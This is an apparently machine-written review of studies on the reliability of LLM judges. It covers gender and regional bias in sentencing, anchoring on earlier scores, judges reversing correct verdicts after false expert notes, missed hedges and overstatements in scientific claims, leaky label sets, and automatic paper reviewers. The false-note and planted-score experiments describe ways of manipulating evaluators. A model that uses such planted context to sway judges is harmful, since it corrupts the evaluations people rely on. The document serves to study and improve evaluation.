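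At a temperature of zero, changing a fact altered the sentence in somewhere between 15% and 18% of cases on average (the paper gives both figures). This is hard to interpret, because any change in the number of months counts and the figure includes chance variation. Hu and colleagues therefore also looked for effects in a consistent direction. For each fact they fitted the model

ln(months + 1) = effect of the fact's value + constant for the case + error.

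The constant accounts for everything particular to a case, so the first term measures the average proportional change in the sentence. They tested 96 values this way. At a significance threshold of 0.1, chance alone would produce about ten significant effects, so they calculated how likely chance was to produce as many as they found. It was unlikely for 14 of the 15 models run at temperature zero.

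Where the defendant's gender mattered, women generally received shorter sentences. Defendants whose household registration was in another province tended to receive longer ones. Both patterns resemble findings about human courts. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models and the victim's age in only one.

Models that changed their sentences more often had fewer significant biases, and raising the temperature produced more changes and fewer detected biases. Random variation can evidently hide a bias, so ranking these models only by how often their output changed would be misleading. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so the results are weak evidence of how large these biases are in current models.

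### Showing the judge an earlier score

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even a meaningless one. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. They answered 25% after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges for a similar effect. The judges scored 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second added that the text was a revision, and the third also added an attempt number and an earlier score. The judge was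 not told that the earlier score was random and always below 4.

The experiment produced 185,271 valid scores. With that many scores, the averages for these 20 texts are precise, but they give little information about other texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling the texts instead of the scores.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when given an earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points with an interval of 0.25 to 1.14, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores dropped by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Scores from two of the Llama models barely changed. Across all judges, the drop was about 0.3 points on three kinds of text but 0.05 on code reviews.

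It is unclear whether this is anchoring, which should make the new score rise with the earlier one. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt said that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt also gave an earlier score. The probabilities it assigned to the possible digits were almost the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. The judge may be responding partly to the number and partly to being told that the text failed before. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise the new one.

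Comparing the second and third conditions does not isolate the effect of the number either, because the third also added the attempt number and changed the layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a matching prompt with an irrelevant number. A ticket number of 2.7 in the same position would serve as this control.

They also told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores. On the summary, the earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 points without this instruction and by 0.46 with it. Because the judge had been told to ignore the earlier score, the 0.46-point drop is the study's clearest evidence of a bias, although it comes from one judge and one text.

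The last part of the study used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of those correctly without the older classifier's label, but only 11.3% with it. For the other 219, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label chosen at random, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. The instruction to disregard the label did help with these messages. With that instruction, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown.

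### Judges that can gather evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a claimed expert opinion still sways judges that can check the answer themselves. Its four judges could query databases, open files and run code to check whether another agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed about 980 records from five test sets, and automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts. The judge first assessed each record three times without a note, and the majority verdict served as the control. It then assessed the record three more times with a short note claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite conclusion.

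Across all five sets, false notes reversed 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet's figure may be too low, because Sonnet had produced the work being judged in two of the sets and may have been biased towards passing it. Its rate on the other three sets was 21%.

In four of the five sets, notes that claimed failure reversed more correct verdicts than notes that claimed success. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where notes that claimed failure reversed 21% of correct verdicts and notes that claimed success reversed 36%. Brown and colleagues suspect that judges are harder to sway where they can run decisive tests, as they can in this set. Sonnet's result fits that explanation, with only 3% of its correct verdicts reversed there, but the results for Opus and GPT-OSS, 37% and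 36%, do not.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived. It passed the work when there was no note, but when the note was included, it wrote that the database evidence strongly indicated success and then failed the work in deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models classify the harmful changes, and the panel found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's. These shares are approximate, since the panel already knew the correct verdicts and Opus was one of its members. The problem in cases like this one is that the judge gave an expert's opinion more weight than its own count of the records, not that it gave the opinion some weight.

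In a separate experiment, Sonnet read failed attempts and marked which types of error each contained. A note that named a reviewer but made no claim had about the same effect as unrelated text of the same length. When the note asserted that certain errors were present, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the error types it had previously left unmarked. A tester who used only notes that made no claim would have missed this effect. When the note only asked Sonnet to check for the errors, it marked 22% to 24%. That smaller effect may not be a bias, because a reasonable grader who is told where to look may find errors that were missed the first time. The experiment had no correct labels for the error types, so it could not show whether the newly marked errors were real.

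Even a hesitant remark by someone who claimed only to have skimmed the work reversed about 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident note. Some of the 8% is probably noise, because the researchers did not subtract the rate at which verdicts change when the judge is rerun on the same input. That omission matters much less for the 26%.

### When an earlier score is evidence

An earlier grader's opinion does not change the correct verdict, but it can be a reason for an uncertain judge to change its mind. Imagine that a judge is 90% sure a transcript should pass, and then learns that a colleague who is right 70% of the time has failed it. If their errors are independent, the probability that the transcript should pass is now

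(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

The judge should be less confident but keep its verdict. If the colleague is right 95% of the time, the probability that the judge's verdict is correct falls to 0.32, and the judge should change it. Numerical scores have no such threshold, so any informative earlier score should move the new one a little.

When GPT-4.1 judged the compliance messages without seeing the classifier's labels, it was right on 48 that the classifier had got wrong, but made mistakes on 52 that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier was therefore at least as likely to be right when the two disagreed, so giving its label some weight would have been sensible in ordinary use. But Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so following them could only do harm. That design measures whether the judge is independent, but not whether seeing earlier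 labels would make it less accurate in practice.

The notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment always contradicted the judge's verdict, so they were true whenever the judge had been wrong. True notes corrected 65% of Opus's errors and 33% of Sonnet's, while false notes reversed each judge's correct verdicts much less often. The judges may have been partly able to tell true notes from false ones, or their original errors may just have been on difficult records where any note would have swayed them.

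These counts give a rough idea of how reliable a reviewer would have to be before the notes helped. Opus lost 287 correct verdicts to false notes and gained 150 from true ones. If a note is right with probability r on every record, and notes that agree with the judge change nothing, the expected gain in correct verdicts is

150r − 287(1 − r).

This is positive when r is above about 0.66. For Sonnet, with 81 gains and 78 losses, the threshold is about 0.49. Many human experts would presumably exceed both thresholds, so genuine reviews might well improve both judges, even though both sometimes defer when they shouldn't.

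Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant earlier scores from the prompt, while Brown and colleagues prefer to teach judges to check a stated verdict against the evidence. The right approach depends on where the verdict came from. A score for an earlier draft may describe faults the writer has since corrected. A score from the same model with the same prompt adds little, because it probably repeats the same errors. The judge should not see even a good reviewer's opinion if the system will later treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

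Telling a judge not to defer can also keep it from correcting its errors. When Brown and colleagues told Sonnet not to defer, false notes reversed 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, but true notes corrected only 12% of its errors instead of 30%. A company whose judge will see real reviews should therefore test it with true and false reviews in realistic proportions, and compare its accuracy with and without them. If the company wants an independent second opinion instead, it should leave the reviews out, or tell the judge to ignore them and check that they don't change its verdicts.

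## Judges of scientific claims

The judges in the last section changed correct verdicts because of irrelevant remarks. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and keep its verdict after a decisive word has changed. In an August 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues tested seven judges for both mistakes on a single criterion, that a scientific sentence should not claim more than its evidence supports. Changing one or two words can change whether a sentence meets this criterion, and people can check the new wording against the evidence.

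### Seven ways to overstate one sentence

Suppose a study supports the sentence "In wet years, the fertiliser may have raised yields on some of the organic wheat farms." The table applies the preprint's seven types of edit to this invented example.

| Edit | Group | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier strengthening | scope | "on all of the organic wheat farms" |
| Domain extension | scope | "on some of the organic wheat and barley farms" |
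| Population widening | scope | "on some of the wheat farms" |
| Tense or modality shift | scope | "the fertiliser may raise yields" |
| Condition removal | strength | the same sentence without "In wet years" |
| Hedge removal | strength | "the fertiliser raised yields" |
| Intensifier addition | strength | "may have substantially raised yields" |

Scope edits make the claim cover more situations, while strength edits make it firmer about the same situations. Condition removal fits poorly in the strength group, which matters for the results, because deleting "In wet years" makes the claim cover dry years too.

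Five other edits serve as controls and should not change the verdict. One changes the formatting, one makes the wording more formal and one reorders the clauses. The other two lengthen the sentence, either by spelling things out ("in years that were wet") or by restating something it already names ("the fertiliser, a product that feeds crops"). Chen and colleagues had planned a sixth control that added hedges, but dropped it because a word like "may" changes the strength of the claim.

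Every verdict-changing edit turns a supported sentence into an overstated one, so the study can't show whether the judges would respond as readily to a correction as to an overstatement.

### People decide whether the claim has grown

One language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked them. The second model had to confirm that each edit kept the facts, made only the requested change, stayed in the same register and did not refer to a source with words such as "this study". Each edit also had to stay within 10% of the original length. These checks removed 24.2% of the pairs, mostly because of length. The judges came from families other than those two, so no model assessed edits written by a model from its own family.

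Three paid annotators who knew the field, not any of these models, decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict. Each annotator labelled all 478 pairs independently. They saw the two sentences in random order with the evidence, and did not know which was the original. They marked which sentence claimed more than the evidence supported, or answered that neither did or that they could not tell. They also had to quote the words that went too far.

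Chen and colleagues decided in advance to keep an edit type in the test only if pairwise agreement between annotators on its pairs was at least 75%. Within each remaining type, they kept the pairs for which most annotators confirmed the intended effect.

An earlier version of the test shows why people had to decide whether an edit made a claim stronger. That version kept an edit only if the checking model classified the new claim as stronger, and the model rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. Each time, it detected the change in wording but classified it as unimportant. A test built this way would contain only edits that a language model can recognize as important, so judges with the same weakness would appear sensitive to changes in claim strength.

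The annotators agreed on 85.2% of all labels, 89.8% of those for scope edits and 88.9% of those for strength edits. Strength edits were therefore about as clear to people as scope edits, although the language-model judges did worse on them. The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate the claim. They confirmed tense shifts least often, in 26 of 45 pairs. They mostly agreed with one another about the other 19, and thought that "may raise" often claimed no more than "may have raised".

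### Padding that changed the claim

Both of the controls that lengthen the sentence failed the agreement test, for two separate reasons.

In 31 of the 46 padded pairs in the first batch (67.4%), most annotators thought one version overstated the evidence. The writing model had padded the sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", "in practice" and "as is often observed". Each of these phrases adds a claim, even though it looks like filler. For example, "As is often observed, the fertiliser may have raised yields" implies that other people have seen the same effect, which the study of organic farms doesn't show.

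Chen and colleagues rewrote the writing model's instructions three times, but it still produced such phrases. They then used a program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list. With the same annotators, the share fell to 5 of 46 (10.9%).

Without human checks, the faulty padding would have made a perfect judge score lower than one that ignored every edit. The perfect judge would have changed its verdict on all 31 overstated sentences, so its invariance on this control would have been only 33%, compared with 100% for the judge that ignored the edits. The same problem could have affected any earlier test that found a bias towards longer answers by padding them, unless somebody checked the content of the padding.

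The filter did not solve the second problem. Agreement on the regenerated pairs was 57.2%, slightly lower than the 60.1% before the filter. One annotator still marked 32 of the 46 pairs as overstated, and the other two marked almost none. They disagreed about clauses that describe something the sentence has already named, a case their instructions did not cover. In the preprint's example, "aerosols" is replaced with "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". The strict annotator has a point, since many aerosols are natural and the clause adds a claim unless the evidence already says that these are artificial.

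In the full set, agreement was 68.9% on padding and 40.4% on restating clauses, so Chen and colleagues excluded both. That was the right decision, but it left only 96 control pairs, which change format, register or word order and add no material to the sentence. The invariance rate therefore does not measure the effect of irrelevant context, which caused most of the judges' problems in the last section.

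### Comparing judges at the same invariance

The judges returned scores, and Chen and colleagues chose the pass mark that turned each score into a verdict. Suppose a judge gives the fertiliser sentence 7 out of 10 and the version without "may have" 5. The verdict changes from pass to fail if the pass mark is 6, but both sentences pass if it is 4, even though removing the hedge lowered the score.

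The pass mark affects the controls too. If the pass mark is 6.5 and reordering the clauses lowers the score from 7 to 6, this small shift changes the verdict. A tester can avoid such changes by setting the pass mark where few scores fall, but this also hides some of the judge's responses to decisive edits. Two judges can therefore have different sensitivity rates only because their pass marks differ.

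In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) edited answers, either harmlessly or to lower their quality, and checked whether judges changed their scores. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo changed its score after 46% of factual errors and kept it after 71% of harmless edits. With a detailed scoring guide, it changed its score after only 27% of factual errors but kept it after 96% of harmless edits. The guide may have made the judge worse at finding errors, but the prompt with the guide also used a scale of only three points, which makes any change of score less likely. These figures can't separate the two explanations.

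Chen and colleagues address this by trying many pass marks for each judge, keeping those at which its invariance is at least 0.90, and reporting the highest sensitivity among them. The table gives the results, with sensitivity also split by type of edit.

| Judge | Invariance (S) | Sensitivity (R) | R, scope | R, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
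| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

The preprint calls this matched invariance, but 0.90 is only a minimum, and the judges' invariance ranges from 0.906 to 0.979. Some judges could not get closer to 0.90 because their scores took very few values. GLM, for example, had only two usable pass marks.

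Some comparisons are still fair. Nemotron and DeepSeek have the same invariance, but Nemotron detected almost twice as many decisive edits. Gemini is better than Mistral on both measures. Haiku and Gemini are harder to rank. Haiku was more sensitive, but it changed its verdict after about 8 of the 96 control edits, compared with 3 for Gemini. If Haiku's pass mark were set to give an invariance of 0.968, its sensitivity might fall below Gemini's.

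Noise does not explain Haiku's lead. Even at a temperature of zero, Haiku gave the same score only 41% of the time when it rescored an identical sentence, while Gemini always repeated its score. But Haiku's variations rarely crossed the pass mark. Its verdict changed after only 8% of the control edits, compared with 56% of the decisive ones.

### What the judges missed

Chen and colleagues found the judges far more invariant than sensitive, with average scores of 0.945 and 0.319. The high invariance is unsurprising, because they chose pass marks that guaranteed at least 0.90. More importantly, at those pass marks the judges kept their verdicts after about two thirds of the edits that people considered decisive. Even Haiku kept its verdict after 44% of them.

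The control edits changed 5.5% of verdicts, so about 26 of the 32 percentage points of average sensitivity depend on the edit being decisive. For Llama 4 Scout, only 7 points do.

The next table shows how often each edit changed a verdict, averaged over the seven judges, and how many pairs the annotators confirmed.

| Edit | Pairs confirmed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier strengthening | 31 of 32 | 44.5% |
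| Domain extension | 25 of 25 | 44.5% |
| Condition removal | 33 of 35 | 37.9% |
| Tense or modality shift | 26 of 45 | 35.8% |
| Population widening | 34 of 42 | 29.9% |
| Intensifier addition | 49 of 51 | 23.5% |
| Hedge removal | 48 of 58 | 21.0% |
| Reordering (control) | 22 of 23 | 8.4% |
| Register shift (control) | 54 of 55 | 5.3% |
| Format shift (control) | 20 of 20 | 2.9% |

Changing "some" to "all" reversed the verdict more than twice as often as deleting "may have", although the annotators found deleted hedges clear enough, with 85.1% agreement.

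These percentages cover changes in either direction, so they may include pairs that a judge got wrong both times. The preprint does not report the correct-flip rate, which would exclude such pairs.

This matters most for hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Such a judge might score the fertiliser sentence higher once "may have" is removed. This bias could cancel the penalty for overstatement in some pairs, leaving the verdict unchanged, and in others it could change the verdict in the wrong direction, which would still be counted as sensitivity. The judges may therefore have handled removed hedges correctly in fewer than 21% of pairs. Publishing the direction of each change would show whether they did.

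Low sensitivity can also hide correct verdicts. If a strict judge rejects both the original and the overstated sentence, it is right about the overstated one, but the pair counts as a miss. A tester would need the judges' verdicts on the original sentences to distinguish this strictness from a failure to notice the edit.

The choice of judges also limits the result. All seven are small or inexpensive models, and they differ widely. Larger models may notice more, but the study does not estimate how much more. The preprint does not name the four domains it covers, and all the sentences are in English.

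### Do judges notice scope better than strength?

Chen and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits. They consider this gap of 0.121 their main structural finding, because other researchers have treated overstatement as one quantity.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each claim in a research paper a single score between 0 and 1 for both its strength and its scope. Eight language models scored 10,641 claims, and two people checked 30 of them. If language models tend to miss removed hedges, these scores will be too low for claims that overstate by leaving out a "may". Averaging over eight models would not correct an error they all share, and 30 checked claims are too few to show whether the error occurs.

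The evidence for a gap between these particular scope and strength edits is fairly good. Scope edits changed more verdicts than strength edits on all seven judges, although the difference for Llama was only 0.003. Resampling the original sentences gave an interval of 0.052 to 0.189 for the gap. When the researchers randomly reassigned the labels "scope" and "strength" to the pairs, a gap as large as the real one appeared less than 0.2% of the time. On the 217 pairs where all three annotators agreed, the gap was 0.125.

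Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33 and had said that a gap below 0.10 would refute their hypothesis. The observed gap was only slightly above 0.10, and much of the interval lies below that threshold.

It is more doubtful whether the distinction between scope and strength explains the gap, because the test contains only seven types of edit. There are 35 ways to divide seven types into a group of four and a group of three. Six of those divisions, including the one in the preprint, produce a gap of at least 0.12, counting those in which the group of three is more sensitive. A division chosen at random would therefore produce a gap this large about one time in six. All six put hedge removal and intensifier addition in the less sensitive group.

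Condition removal is the odd member of the strength group, and the definition seems to put it in the scope group. Moving it there makes the average sensitivity 0.382 for scope and 0.223 for strength, which widens the gap to 0.159. This division accounts for about 71% of the variation between the seven types, compared with 40% for the original. It should be treated as a new hypothesis, since many explanations can fit seven numbers once they are known. Chen and colleagues mention another division, chosen after they saw the results, that accounts for 50%.

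The results suggest that these judges often miss hedges and intensifiers. Before the test, the researchers expected strength edits to be hard for judges because deleted words leave nothing in the text to detect. The results don't fit that explanation, since deleting a condition changed 37.9% of verdicts, while adding a visible word such as "substantially" changed only 23.5%. The verdicts may depend mainly on what a claim is about, and only a little on words that express certainty or degree.

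The length of the edits does not seem to explain the gap either. Scope and strength edits changed sentence length by similar amounts (medians of 5.0% and 5.3%), but scope edits usually lengthened sentences and strength edits usually shortened them. The judges scored longer sentences slightly higher, which should have hidden some of the overstatement in scope edits. Chen and colleagues conclude that 0.121 is a lower bound. This would follow if sensitivity counted only score changes in the correct direction, but it counts changes in both directions, so a preference for longer sentences could also add wrong changes to the scope total. The effect is probably small either way, because the correlations between length and score were weak (0.025 to 0.114).

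The model that checked the edits seemed to have the same weakness. When the researchers asked it whether the new sentence claimed more than the old one, it answered yes for 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits. It was given both sentences, so its misses can't be due to scoring them separately or to a badly placed pass mark. People had not labelled these pairs, but they confirmed more than 80% of each kind of edit in the set they did label, so most of the model's "no" answers were probably wrong.

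### Asking for accuracy

The preprint also uses the distinction between scope and strength to explain a strange result about models that write summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader, for instance because the summary dropped a quantifier, moved a finding from the past tense to the present or turned it into a recommendation. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies multiplied the odds of such a conclusion by 1.90 (interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied between models. DeepSeek added broader conclusions to 29 of 100 summaries with a simple prompt and 67 with the accuracy prompt, while for Claude 3.5 Sonnet the number fell from 14 to 8.

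Chen and colleagues suggest that a model asked for accuracy tries to sound certain, so it would narrow a claim's scope but drop its hedges and conditions. They did not run the experiment, although their abstract and conclusion present the fall in scope and rise in strength as a finding. They mark both effects as unmeasured in the results section, and the values in an appendix (a fall of 0.09 for scope and a rise of 0.14 for strength) are predictions.

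The published counts from the summary study don't support the predicted fall in scope. With the accuracy prompt, the number of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 200 summaries that moved a finding from the past to the present tense, which the preprint classifies as a scope edit, rose from 23 to 33. For GPT-4 Turbo it rose from 41 to 47. The number of summaries that dropped a quantifier, another kind of scope change, stayed at 31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell slightly for GPT-4 Turbo, from 51 to 47. Peters and Chin-Yee did not count deleted hedges, so strength may have risen as predicted, but that would not explain why the broader conclusions they did count became more common.

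Those counts may include summaries that changed the tense without claiming more than the evidence supported. Peters and Chin-Yee compare each summary only with the original wording, so they treat every change from the past to the present tense as a broader claim. When Chen and colleagues showed people such changes together with the evidence, the people confirmed an overstatement in only 58% of pairs.

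Neither study tested the effect of telling a judge to be more accurate, so a developer can't conclude from them that such an instruction would make a judge miss more hedges or fewer. The preprint has a similar gap on two common remedies for unreliable judges, majority voting over several runs and over several models. Chen and colleagues predict that voting will raise invariance without raising sensitivity. Their main text describes the test as if they had run it, but an appendix lists it as still to be done.

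### Labels that surface features can predict

Judges' agreement with human labels looks respectable even though they miss so many decisive edits. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the label sets, because surface features alone predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in public ones. They trained three simple predictors on each set. One received only the length of a response, another received ten counts such as punctuation marks, digits and hedging words, and the third received short strings of characters. None received the evidence or the question. The researchers tested each predictor on items it had not been trained on, and kept items from the same source together where they could, so that a predictor could not succeed by recognising a document.

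When the predictors saw both responses in a pair, the best predictor matched 54.7% of the labels in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench. A fifth set, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual responses, which surface features predicted poorly, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.07. Among the four paired sets, RM-Bench's labels were the hardest to predict, probably because its designers wrote every response in three styles so that style could not identify the better answer.

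For comparison, the researchers ran the same predictors on training pairs that some of them had built. The labels record which of two writing instructions produced each text, and the predictors matched 99.6% of them. A judge could therefore score nearly 100% on such a set without comparing any claim with its evidence.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the public sets look safe when a predictor is given one response at a time, and that the problem appears only when it is given both. They reach this conclusion partly by comparing different units, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30 for single MT-Bench responses and an accuracy of 67.4% for pairs. The chance-corrected agreement for pairs is 0.35, so the difference is small. For RewardBench, agreement is lower with pairs (0.25) than with single responses (0.30). The leak is present in both cases, but giving the predictor both responses does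 not reliably make it worse.

They propose that the makers of label sets report a quantity called validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best surface predictor.

A set's validation power is the gap between human agreement with its labels and the score of a surface predictor. On a set where human agreement is 0.40 and a surface predictor reaches 0.35, the gap is only 0.05, so a judge's score gives almost no evidence that it reads the content. The results for the public sets don't include human agreement, so their validation power is still unknown.

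Leaking labels are a good reason to distrust high agreement, but they don't show why no one reported that judges are insensitive to the strength of a claim. None of the five sets marks which pairs differ in a hedge or a quantifier, so Chen and colleagues could not check whether the labels would have revealed this insensitivity. A simpler explanation is that these sets compare answers to general requests, and a single "may" probably determines which answer is better in only a few of their pairs.

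The statement that earlier work had never measured sensitivity is also wrong. Two years before the preprint, Doddapaneni and colleagues made 1,884 edits that should lower a score and 516 that should not, and reported results for both. They had people check the edits meant to lower a score, and their judges missed more than half of these on average. But they compared judges without matching them on invariance, and their checkers knew which answer had been edited. The preprint's blind labelling and common minimum for invariance improve on that test and would be worth keeping in a repeat with larger judges, reverse edits and controls that add text.

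## Judges of research papers

A deleted "may" is harder for a judge to notice in a research paper than in a single sentence. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested automatic reviewers, judges that read a whole paper, write a review and give the paper an overall score. They broke one link in each paper's argument and compared the new review with the review of the original. None of the twelve judges reacted significantly more to the broken arguments than to harmless edits. The study appeared in August 2025, and its newest judge is GPT-4.1.

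### Breaking one link in the argument

Dycke and Gurevych divide a paper's argument, which they call its research logic, into four layers. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings that the paper offers as its contribution. A finding is sound only if the conclusions it rests on are all sound and together sufficient to support it. Conclusions depend on results in the same way. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can mostly check the other links from the paper alone, so Dycke and Gurevych edited only results, conclusions and findings.

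GPT-4o-mini summarised the paper's goal, listed the claimed contributions, kept the empirical ones and ranked them by relevance to the goal. It then linked conclusions to findings and results to conclusions. Three annotators checked 139 of the extracted elements and found 77% factually accurate. GPT-4o-mini then altered one element connected to the top-ranked finding and rewrote the passages that stated it.

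| Edited element | Change | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | turns a correlation into a cause, reverses a cause, or drops a condition | a model that beat certain earlier methods now beats "all existing models" |
| Conclusion | adds a result that no experiment produced | a 5% gain in accuracy is joined by a 7% gain |
| Result | weakens or negates a result that a conclusion needs | a consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

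These soundness-critical edits are all forward counterfactuals, since they make accepted papers worse. The study therefore can't show whether the judges would credit a repaired argument. The changes also span more than one clause. A critical version contains 2.6 separate edits on average, partly because a paper may state the same claim in several places.

The controls are soundness-neutral versions of the same papers. Another model switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language mistakes or rearranged the layout. These versions contain 5.8 edits on average and change slightly more text than the critical ones. A reviewer could still reasonably give a lower overall score to a paper with grammatical mistakes, but the average effect of the neutral edits was close to zero for most judges.

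### Critical and neutral edits compared

The test set has 133 papers on artificial intelligence and language processing, with 391 critical and 540 neutral versions. Nine of the judges are general models given either a generic prompt or the conference's reviewing guidelines. TreeReviewer organises a review as a tree of questions, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer are models trained on peer reviews.

Dycke and Gurevych measured the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score in each review. They calculated how much each measure changed from the original paper's review to the edited paper's review, then compared the average change after critical edits with the average change after neutral ones. If a judge notices the flaws, critical edits should add soundness comments, reduce praise and lower the score.

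The study plots the average changes without giving their values or numerical intervals, but it reports the gap between them. In the next table, the gap is the absolute difference between the two average changes, divided by the standard deviation of the neutral changes and averaged over the three measures. The other columns give p-values, corrected for the number of judges tested.

| Judge | Gap | p, soundness comments | p, positive statements | p, score |
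|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer2 | 0.126 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1, generic prompt | 0.078 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4, generic prompt | 0.072 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek 14B, generic prompt | 0.063 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic prompt | 0.063 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.042 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| TreeReviewer | 0.040 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, generic prompt | 0.018 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
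| Artificial reviewer that reports every flaw | 1.702 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The four judges left out of the table had gaps between 0.029 and 0.053, also without a significant result.

The non-significant difference rules out judges that react to flaws reliably, but not judges that catch a few. With 391 critical and 540 neutral versions, the gap on one measure has a standard error of roughly 0.07 standard deviations, if the versions count as independent. Suppose a judge's scores for harmless versions have a standard deviation of about one point, and the judge takes off one point whenever it catches a flaw. Catching a quarter of the flaws would lower its average score by 0.25 points, which the study would probably detect. Catching one in ten would lower it by only 0.1 points, which the study would probably miss.

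The artificial reviewer in the last row supports the method less than it appears to. The researchers built it by paraphrasing GPT-4o-mini's reviews of the original papers and, for the critical versions, adding a comment on the flaw and lowering the score. It reacts to every flaw, and its reviews otherwise hardly vary. Of all the statements in its reviews of an original and a neutral version, 96% appeared in both, compared with 27% to 57% for the real judges that the researchers checked. A partial reaction from one of those noisier judges would be much harder to detect.

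Dycke and Gurevych rank the judges by the size of the gap and observe that generic prompts did better than prompts with guidelines. This ranking is probably noise. If no judge reacted to the flaws, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.05, and the average for the twelve judges is 0.057. The gap also doesn't show direction, so a judge that became more lenient toward flawed papers would rank as high as one that became stricter by the same amount.

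The study also concludes from the low overlap between reviews that the judges are sensitive to superficial changes in the text. That may be right, but without repeated reviews of the same unchanged text as a baseline, the study can't separate this sensitivity from chance variation. The missing baseline matters most for Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which ran with some randomness in their output.

### Did the edits create real flaws?

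Three postgraduate researchers assessed 92 critical versions from 10 papers. By their combined verdicts, 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness and 79.4% changed no more than necessary.

The three annotators agreed much less than the 90.2% figure suggests, because a majority vote counts an edit as damaging even if one of them objects. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether an edit damaged soundness was 0.20, which corresponds to agreement on 60% of cases if the choice was yes or no. That is well below the 75% minimum that Chen and colleagues set for their edits to scientific sentences.

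Annotators disagreed more often about edited conclusions (40%) and findings (33%). It is unclear whether these are rates within each type or shares of all disagreements, and only 25 versions had more than one annotator, so the percentages are rough. The annotators' comments suggest that some disagreements came from edits such as inserting the word "significant", which some readers take as a statistical claim and others as ordinary emphasis.

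These doubts do not account for the main result. If a tenth of the edits were harmless, a sensitive judge's average reaction would shrink by about a tenth, and even if 40% were harmless, more than half of it would remain. But a single missed flaw, especially in a finding or a conclusion, is weak evidence against a judge, because a competent reader might also have seen nothing wrong.

A reviewer may also notice a real error and reasonably leave it out. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on automatic reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, two people inspected 35 planted errors. They agreed that 22 belonged in a review and that 9 were too minor to mention. A reviewer who reported all the errors except those 9 would appear to miss 26% of them.

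### Finding one altered claim in a long paper

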